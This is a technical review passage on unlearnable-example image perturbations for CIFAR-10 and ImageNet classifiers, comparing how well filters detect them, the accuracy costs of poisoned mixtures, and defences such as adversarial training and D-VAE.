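A deep network learns the noise when every training image carries it. A ResNet-18 that Zhu and colleagues trained on such data correctly classified 99.98% of poisoned validation images but only 13.63% of clean ones. When they added one class's noise to images from another class, the network predicted the noise's class 99.53% of the time and the image's class 0.18%.

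The network could still use the noise after both brightness shifts, scoring 99.82% and 90.96%. This may be because the matching filter's coefficients add up to 1 and are followed by a last entry of −1. The entries therefore sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every pixel doesn't change the filter's response.

Random changes to individual pixels do disrupt autoregressive patterns. Zhu and colleagues added random values of up to 32 levels to the bare noise patterns. The network then recognised only 10% to 13% of the autoregressive patterns, about what guessing would give, compared with 85% to 89% of the error-minimising ones. An autoregressive pattern is defined by exact relations between neighbouring values, and independent changes destroy those relations. A filter that adds such noise and looks for changed predictions could therefore detect autoregressive perturbations, at least in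 a network that relies on the shortcut.

What the network learns before the noise dominates training matters more for Iterative Filtering. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at four learning rates, and the highest clean test accuracy it reached at any point in training was 65.70% with autoregressive noise and 40.80% with sample-wise error-minimising noise. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' gradient measurements, in which autoregressive noise hardly changed the direction of learning for the first four epochs.

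*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, by Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), offers a different account of the damage. They point out that a linear classifier trained on unlearnable data still reaches over 30% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, while deep networks can fall to 10%. A linear shortcut alone would not explain why the deeper network does worse. They propose examining the mutual information between a network's features for the clean images and its features for their poisoned versions. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

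Their estimate was 0.71 for clean training data, 0.64 for error-minimising noise and 0.56 for autoregressive noise, the lowest of the eight existing methods compared. By this measure, autoregressive noise distorts the features more than error-minimising noise, which Iterative Filtering detects well. The account may explain why autoregressive noise is harmful, but not why it is hard to detect. The measurement can't be used as a detector either, because it requires the clean version of every image.

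### What happens in a mixture

Neither Iterative Filtering nor Deep k-NN usefully separates poisoned from clean examples in CIFAR-10 mixtures. Iterative Filtering flags almost nothing at poison ratios up to 60% and almost everything at 80%.

The added classes can explain why the filter flags almost nothing. If the network recognises frogs but not the noise, each round relabels a similar share of clean and poisoned frogs as "frog-2", until the network predicts that label for nearly all of them.

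In the 80% result, roughly 2,300 of the 50,000 images pass the filter. About 74% of them are clean, compared with 20% of the whole dataset, so the network must have picked up some difference between clean and perturbed images. The retrieval round may have spoiled the result. It trains on the images that still have their original labels, and if most of those carry autoregressive noise, the network can still learn a lot about the pictures before stopping. At an accuracy near the 65.70% peak, it would return about two thirds of the clean images that earlier rounds had sorted correctly.

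This explanation is inferred from the final error rates. Yu, Zheng and colleagues did not plot learning curves for autoregressive noise, so it is unclear whether the network learns this noise too late or never learns it before training stops. If it learns the noise late, longer training might help, unless by then it has learned the clean images equally well. Longer training would not help if the clean images keep the network from learning the noise.

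A network fully trained on a mixture of clean and autoregressive images probably does respond to the noise, though it is still unknown when in training this starts. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained networks on 40% of CIFAR-10, all clean, and reached 90.84% accuracy on clean test images. Adding autoregressive images as the other 60% lowered this to 87.63%. With only 20% clean images, accuracy was 87.90% without the poisoned images and 83.28% with them. If the networks had learned only the picture content of the added images, accuracy should have risen.

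The type of network may matter as well. Zhu and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on images that all carried autoregressive noise, and it still scored 82.51% on clean test images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 14.90% for a DenseNet. Both groups found that the noise works on a ResNet-18, the network used in the detection experiments. But the 82.51% result shows that the noise can have little effect on a network, and nobody has explained what determines whether this happens.

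### Could a purpose-built detector work?

The matching filter looks like an ideal detector, because it returns exactly zero on the noise. In a poisoned image, however, the noise lies on top of a picture. Filtering is linear, so for a filter f, a picture x and noise δ from the matching class,

$$f\star(x+\delta)=f\star x+f\star\delta=f\star x$$

where ⋆ means sliding the filter across the image. The response to the poisoned image is the same as the response to the clean picture. The noise leaves its trace in the other classes' filters, which respond to it while the matching filter does not.

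The table continues the one-dimensional example. Class A uses the coefficients 1.5 and −0.5. Class B uses 0.5 and 0.5, which gives the filter (0.5, 0.5, −1). Each filter fits at two positions, so it returns two numbers.

| Row of pixels | Values | Class A's filter | Class B's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, clean | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Flat, with class A's noise | 11, 12, 12.5, 12.75 | 0, 0 | −1, −0.5 |
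| Textured, clean | 10, 14, 9, 13 | 7, −6.5 | 3, −1.5 |
| Textured, with class A's noise | 11, 16, 11.5, 15.75 | 7, −6.5 | 2, −2 |

A zero response from class A's filter isn't enough to identify a poisoned row, because a clean flat area also gives zero. In flat areas, comparing the responses of class A's and class B's filters reveals the poisoned row. But in textured areas the image itself produces large responses, so someone without the clean original couldn't tell that class B's responses had changed.

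A detector could therefore search each image for its smoothest patches and check whether the filter for the image's own class responds unusually weakly there. The patches would have to vary by less than the noise, which averages about 4.6 levels per pixel value. Plain white or black backgrounds would work less well, because clipping pixel values to the valid range removes part of the noise and breaks the autoregressive rule. JPEG compression would also remove much of the fine detail that the detector needs.

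The defender must also know the coefficients. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues published theirs, so perturbations that reuse them are easy to test for. Perturbations are harder to detect if the attacker spends 11 hours searching for new coefficients.

A defender might be able to estimate unknown coefficients, since there are only eight per class and channel, and every 32-by-32 channel contains 900 positions of the window. The defender could take smooth patches from all images of a class and fit the eight coefficients that best predict each pixel from its neighbours. Clean images in the mixture might do little harm, since perfectly flat patches fit any coefficients that add up to 1. But camera noise and compression patterns in real photographs have their own regularities, which could mislead the fit. No one appears to have published an attempt at such a detector.

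### A detector made for another kind of noise

Specialised tests can work well. The edge-pixel detector from Li et al. (2025) recognises images altered by convolution with an accuracy of about 88% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet. It uses only 12 numbers per image, the totals of the red, green and blue values along each of the four edges. The attack applies the same blurring filter to every image of a class, which darkens the borders, probably because the filter treats everything outside the image as black.

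The detector is meant to let all other noise pass, including autoregressive noise. Li et al. use it only to decide when to apply their repair method, COIN, which shifts pixels by small random amounts. On one convolution-based attack against CIFAR-10, COIN raised average test accuracy from 24.92% to 72.41%.

The dark border is a side effect of the attack, and the shortcut doesn't seem to depend on it. An attacker could probably avoid the border, with little loss of effectiveness, by padding the image with mirrored pixels before filtering. The autoregressive rule is harder to give up because it is the shortcut. An attacker can change the coefficients but must use the same ones throughout a class, or the network has no shortcut to learn. A detector that estimates the coefficients from the data might therefore stay effective longer than one that checks for dark borders.

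A defender who doesn't know which noise to expect would need several specialised detectors, and their false alarms add up. Five detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of clean images would together flag about 23% of them if their mistakes were independent.

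## When is filtering worth the trouble?

Filtering is worth the trouble when most of the data is poisoned and the trainer can repair the flagged images, or when the trainer wants to leave out images whose owners object. It gains almost nothing against the older perturbations at low poison ratios, because a network trained on the unfiltered data does about as well as one trained on only the clean images. Some perturbations from 2025 do far more damage when mixed with clean data, and their makers did not test them against any of the image filters.

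### What leaving the images in costs

The harm from unlearnable examples is the difference in accuracy between a network trained on the whole mixture and one trained only on its clean part. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 in 2022. When 40% of the data was clean, the clean part alone gave 90.8% accuracy. Adding autoregressive images lowered this to 87.6%, and adding error-minimising images lowered it to 88.3%. When only 5% was clean, the clean part alone gave 75.0%, and adding the same kinds of images lowered this to 62.7% and 67.8% respectively. With error-maximising images, accuracy was 87.8% in the 40% case and 76.5% in the 5% case. Their table labels the error-minimising and error-maximising rows with each other's citations, so the two may be swapped.

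The lowest poison ratio in that experiment was 60%. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison in *FUSE* at poison ratios from 10% to 90%, using error-minimising noise and their own FUSE noise, which spreads over all frequencies. *When Priors Backfire* covers the same range for a pretrained network and includes its own noise, BAIT, which is designed to defeat pretraining. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the poisoned images to the clean ones.

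| Experiment and noise | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, error-minimising | – | – | −2.5 | −3.3 | −2.3 |
| 2022, autoregressive | – | – | −3.2 | −4.6 | −4.9 |
| FUSE paper, error-minimising | +0.5 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 | +2.6 |
| FUSE paper, FUSE noise | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Pretrained, error-minimising | +0.4 | +1.7 | +4.0 | +6.6 | +9.7 |
| Pretrained, BAIT | 0.0 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +4.3 |

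When 20% or 40% of the training images are unlearnable, no kind of noise in the table lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points. Differences below about one point probably mean little. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, a dataset with 10% error-minimising images gave 95.29% accuracy, slightly higher than the 94.66% from a fully clean one.

The 2022 and 2026 experiments gave conflicting results on whether error-minimising images hurt or help, possibly because they used different noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used sample-wise noise with a limited Euclidean length, while Cai and colleagues used class-wise noise with the usual limit of 8 levels per pixel value.

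FUSE and BAIT therefore give little reason to improve detection at low ratios. Both reduce accuracy to near chance when every image carries the noise, but the worst loss in any mixture was 1.1 points for FUSE, at a ratio of 70%, and 0.5 points for BAIT, at 30%. Cai and colleagues count a mixture as a success when training on it gives the same accuracy as training on its clean part alone, because the network has then learned nothing from the owner's images. In that case, the trainer has lost only the time spent training on them.

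A bad filter can reduce accuracy more than the poison does. When 20% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images contain error-minimising noise, Deep k-NN keeps only about 15,000 images. In the two experiments that trained from scratch, a clean set of that size gave accuracies of 86.4% and 89.9%, compared with about 94% for the unfiltered mixture.

### When the poison is concentrated in one class

All of these mixtures spread the poison evenly over the classes. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues poisoned only the bird images in CIFAR-10, which are 10% of the training data. The network's accuracy on clean bird images fell to nearly zero, while its accuracy on the other nine classes was largely unaffected.

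A trainer therefore needs to know how many clean images each class has left. The trainer can easily check this with a few trusted images per class, without any filter. If every bird image is poisoned, dropping them would leave no birds to learn from, so the trainer has to repair the images or collect new ones.

### Noise designed to work in a mixture

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, report much greater harm. Adding their images to a clean half of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 91.16% to 69.68%, and they report a decline at every ratio they tested. Adding error-minimising images instead raised accuracy from 91.16% to 92.51%.

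The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach, given how much the classes overlap. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from each image's neighbours. For an image x_i, the estimated probability of class c is

$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\;y_j=c}s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i}s(x_j,x_i)}$$

where s is a similarity that shrinks with distance in a ResNet-18's feature space. The estimated Bayes error is one minus the average of the highest class probability. They adjust the noise to raise this estimate, within the usual limit of 8/255, which moves images towards other classes.

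Deep k-NN in its original form might work better on this noise than on any older perturbation, because the noise surrounds images with neighbours from other classes. But the noise makes the neighbours' labels more evenly divided, and an image's own label may still win the vote. On fully poisoned CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 5.65% to 24.53%, so the leading class still held about 75% of the weight on average. Clean images would also gain poisoned neighbours from other classes, which could cause false alarms.

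Iterative Filtering seems a poor match for this noise, because Zhang and colleagues make their images ambiguous instead of easy to learn. They report no test against either filter.

Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, imitate the effect of wrong labels while keeping the labels correct:

1. Train one network on clean images plus the owner's images with random wrong labels. This network is meant to be bad.
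2. Train a second network on the same images with correct labels, with noise on the owner's images.
3. During training, repeatedly adjust the noise to bring the second network's weights closer to those of the bad one.

This works well only with stronger noise. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, where a fully clean dataset gave 94.2%.

| Largest change per pixel value | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% |
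|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| 16/255 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 25/255 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

Yu and Sakuma compare every mixture with the fully clean dataset, which exaggerates the harm at high poisoning ratios. With 80% of the images poisoned at 8/255, the network scored 90.9%, although the clean fifth of CIFAR-10 alone gave only 84% to 88% in the earlier experiments. Noise at this usual strength may therefore do no harm. Noise at 25/255 clearly does, since even with 20% of the images poisoned, accuracy is about 5 points below the 93.75% that Cai and colleagues measured for the clean 80% alone. A filter that is reliable at low poisoning ratios would be useful against the stronger noise, although noise this strong changes pixel values by up to 10% of their range and should be easier to see.

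Of these four methods, only Yu and Sakuma's includes a detection test, and it identifies poisoned sources rather than individual images. The trainer fits a separate network to each source's data and measures its accuracy on clean test images. A network trained on a fully poisoned source has very low accuracy, so the test detected the poisoned sources every time. It would not help with a website that hosts both clean and poisoned images.

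### Repairing only the flagged images

Yu, Zheng and colleagues tested how much Iterative Filtering helps a trainer on CIFAR-10. They combined it with DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the perturbation. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged first over all five perturbations they tested and then over the four other than the one-pixel shortcut.

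| Poison ratio | Average over | No defence | Purify every image | Purify flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | All five | 91.8 | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| | Without one-pixel | 91.8 | 89.7 | 92.3 |
| 80% | All five | 87.5 | 85.9 | 90.6 |
| | Without one-pixel | 87.5 | 89.8 | 90.8 |

At 60%, filtering and purifying raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over doing nothing. With robust error-minimising noise, it lowered accuracy from 91.71% to 91.51%. At 80%, the gain was a more useful 3.1 points.

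Purifying every image looks bad mainly because of the one-pixel shortcut, for which accuracy was only about 70%. Excluding that attack, when 80% of the images are poisoned, purifying everything gives accuracy within a percentage point of purifying only the flagged images, and it needs no filter. When 60% are poisoned, filtering first has a larger advantage because more of the images are clean, and purifying clean images loses detail.

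The autoregressive results say little about the filter, because it flagged almost nothing at a 60% ratio and almost everything at 80%.

Yu, Zheng and colleagues did not test the simplest option, dropping the flagged images, but the other experiments allow a rough estimate. With error-minimising noise at an 80% ratio, the filter leaves about 9,100 clean images and fewer than 100 poisoned ones. Training on 10,000 clean images gave 84.3% accuracy in Cai and colleagues' experiment and 87.9% in the 2022 one. Leaving the flagged images in gave 87.9%, and purifying them gave 91.5%. Dropping them would therefore probably be no better than leaving them in. Most of the benefit seems to come from purifying the images, so a filter without a good repair method may not improve accuracy at all.

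Dropping images makes later training faster, since an epoch on a fifth of the data takes about a fifth of the time. But Iterative Filtering has to train a new network in every round, so filtering is worth the time only if the trainer will use the cleaned dataset many times.

### Defences that need no detection

A trainer can also treat every image the same way. The next table gives percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images after training on clean or fully poisoned data. The figures are from Cai and colleagues, except the one for Mixup with autoregressive noise. Their figure for that pairing matches an earlier result for half-strength noise, so the table uses the full-strength result from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.

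| Defence | Clean data | Error-minimising | Autoregressive | One-pixel | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.66 | 10.16 | 11.75 | 15.56 | 9.41 |
| Mixup | 95.01 | 32.83 | 11.40 | 33.13 | 14.35 |
| Adversarial training | 84.99 | 84.80 | 83.17 | 11.08 | 10.80 |
| Orthogonal projection | 90.16 | 65.17 | 13.03 | 87.94 | 10.50 |
| Autoencoder (D-VAE) | 93.29 | 91.42 | 91.77 | 88.95 | 12.23 |

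Strong augmentation takes the least work of any defence but is usually the weakest. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, doesn't reduce accuracy on clean data, but it leaves autoregressive noise fully effective. Blending scales the noise, and scaling doesn't affect how well the noise matches its filter. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, raised accuracy to 76.40% against the one-pixel shortcut but did little against the other kinds of perturbation.

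Adversarial training works on both error-minimising and autoregressive noise, but it lowers accuracy on clean data by about ten points. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues adjusted each image seven times per training step, which takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. The trainer must also choose how strong the added noise should be. In their experiment, autoregressive data gave 33.22% accuracy at the weakest setting and 81.27% at a setting four times as strong, but the stronger setting lowered accuracy on clean data from 87.07% to 81.19%. Adversarial training reached only 74.5% accuracy on Zhang and colleagues' noise.

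Orthogonal projection trains a linear classifier on the suspect data and removes from every image the directions the classifier relies on. It therefore fails on autoregressive noise, which is not linearly separable. Against Yu and Sakuma's noise, it lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 47.2% at an 80% ratio.

The trainer has to choose a compression level without knowing which kind of noise the data contains. *When Priors Backfire* reports JPEG results for a pretrained network that scores 84.10% on clean, uncompressed data. On clean data, light compression (quality 90) lowered accuracy to 82.64%, and heavy compression (quality 10) lowered it to 73.95%. At quality 10, a dataset with error-minimising noise scored 74.46%, so compression had removed the noise's effect entirely. With BAIT noise, accuracy was only 27.48% at quality 20 but 68.08% at quality 10.

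D-VAE, an autoencoder that reconstructs each image without the perturbation, has the best results in the table. It lowers accuracy on clean data by only 1.4 points and restores accuracy to about 90% for all three older perturbations. A trainer who only wants accuracy has little need for a filter against those three. Neither D-VAE nor any other defence in the table helps much against FUSE.

Researchers keep developing new perturbations to counter existing defences, as they did with robust error-minimising noise against adversarial training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, add a colour shift for each class to the usual pixel noise, because defences that remove fine detail tend to leave the overall colour intact.

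When a training set mixes clean and unlearnable images, these defences also impair learning from the clean ones. If 20% of the images carry error-minimising noise, an undefended network reaches about 94% accuracy, while adversarial training reaches only about 85% even on fully clean data. At that ratio, training without a defence is better unless the noise is one of the few kinds that do real harm in a mixture.

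### When the trainer still needs to know which images

None of these defences identifies which pictures to leave out. A trainer who wants to respect the owners' wishes needs that information, because repairing a protected picture defeats its protection. Someone checking whether a supplier has delivered usable images needs it too. In both cases, filtering should come before any compression, which could erase the noise that the filter detects.

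If the aim is to exclude pictures whose owners did not want them used, the right measure is the catch rate, the share of protected pictures removed, rather than test accuracy, which a few thousand protected pictures may not reduce. The catch rate is lowest where protected pictures are rare, as they probably are in most web collections. At a 20% ratio of error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, Iterative Filtering would leave most of the protected images in the training set, while Deep k-NN would remove nearly all of them along with most of the clean ones. A trainer with far more data than needed might accept that loss. The choice is easier on the ImageNet subset, where Iterative Filtering works well even at this ratio.
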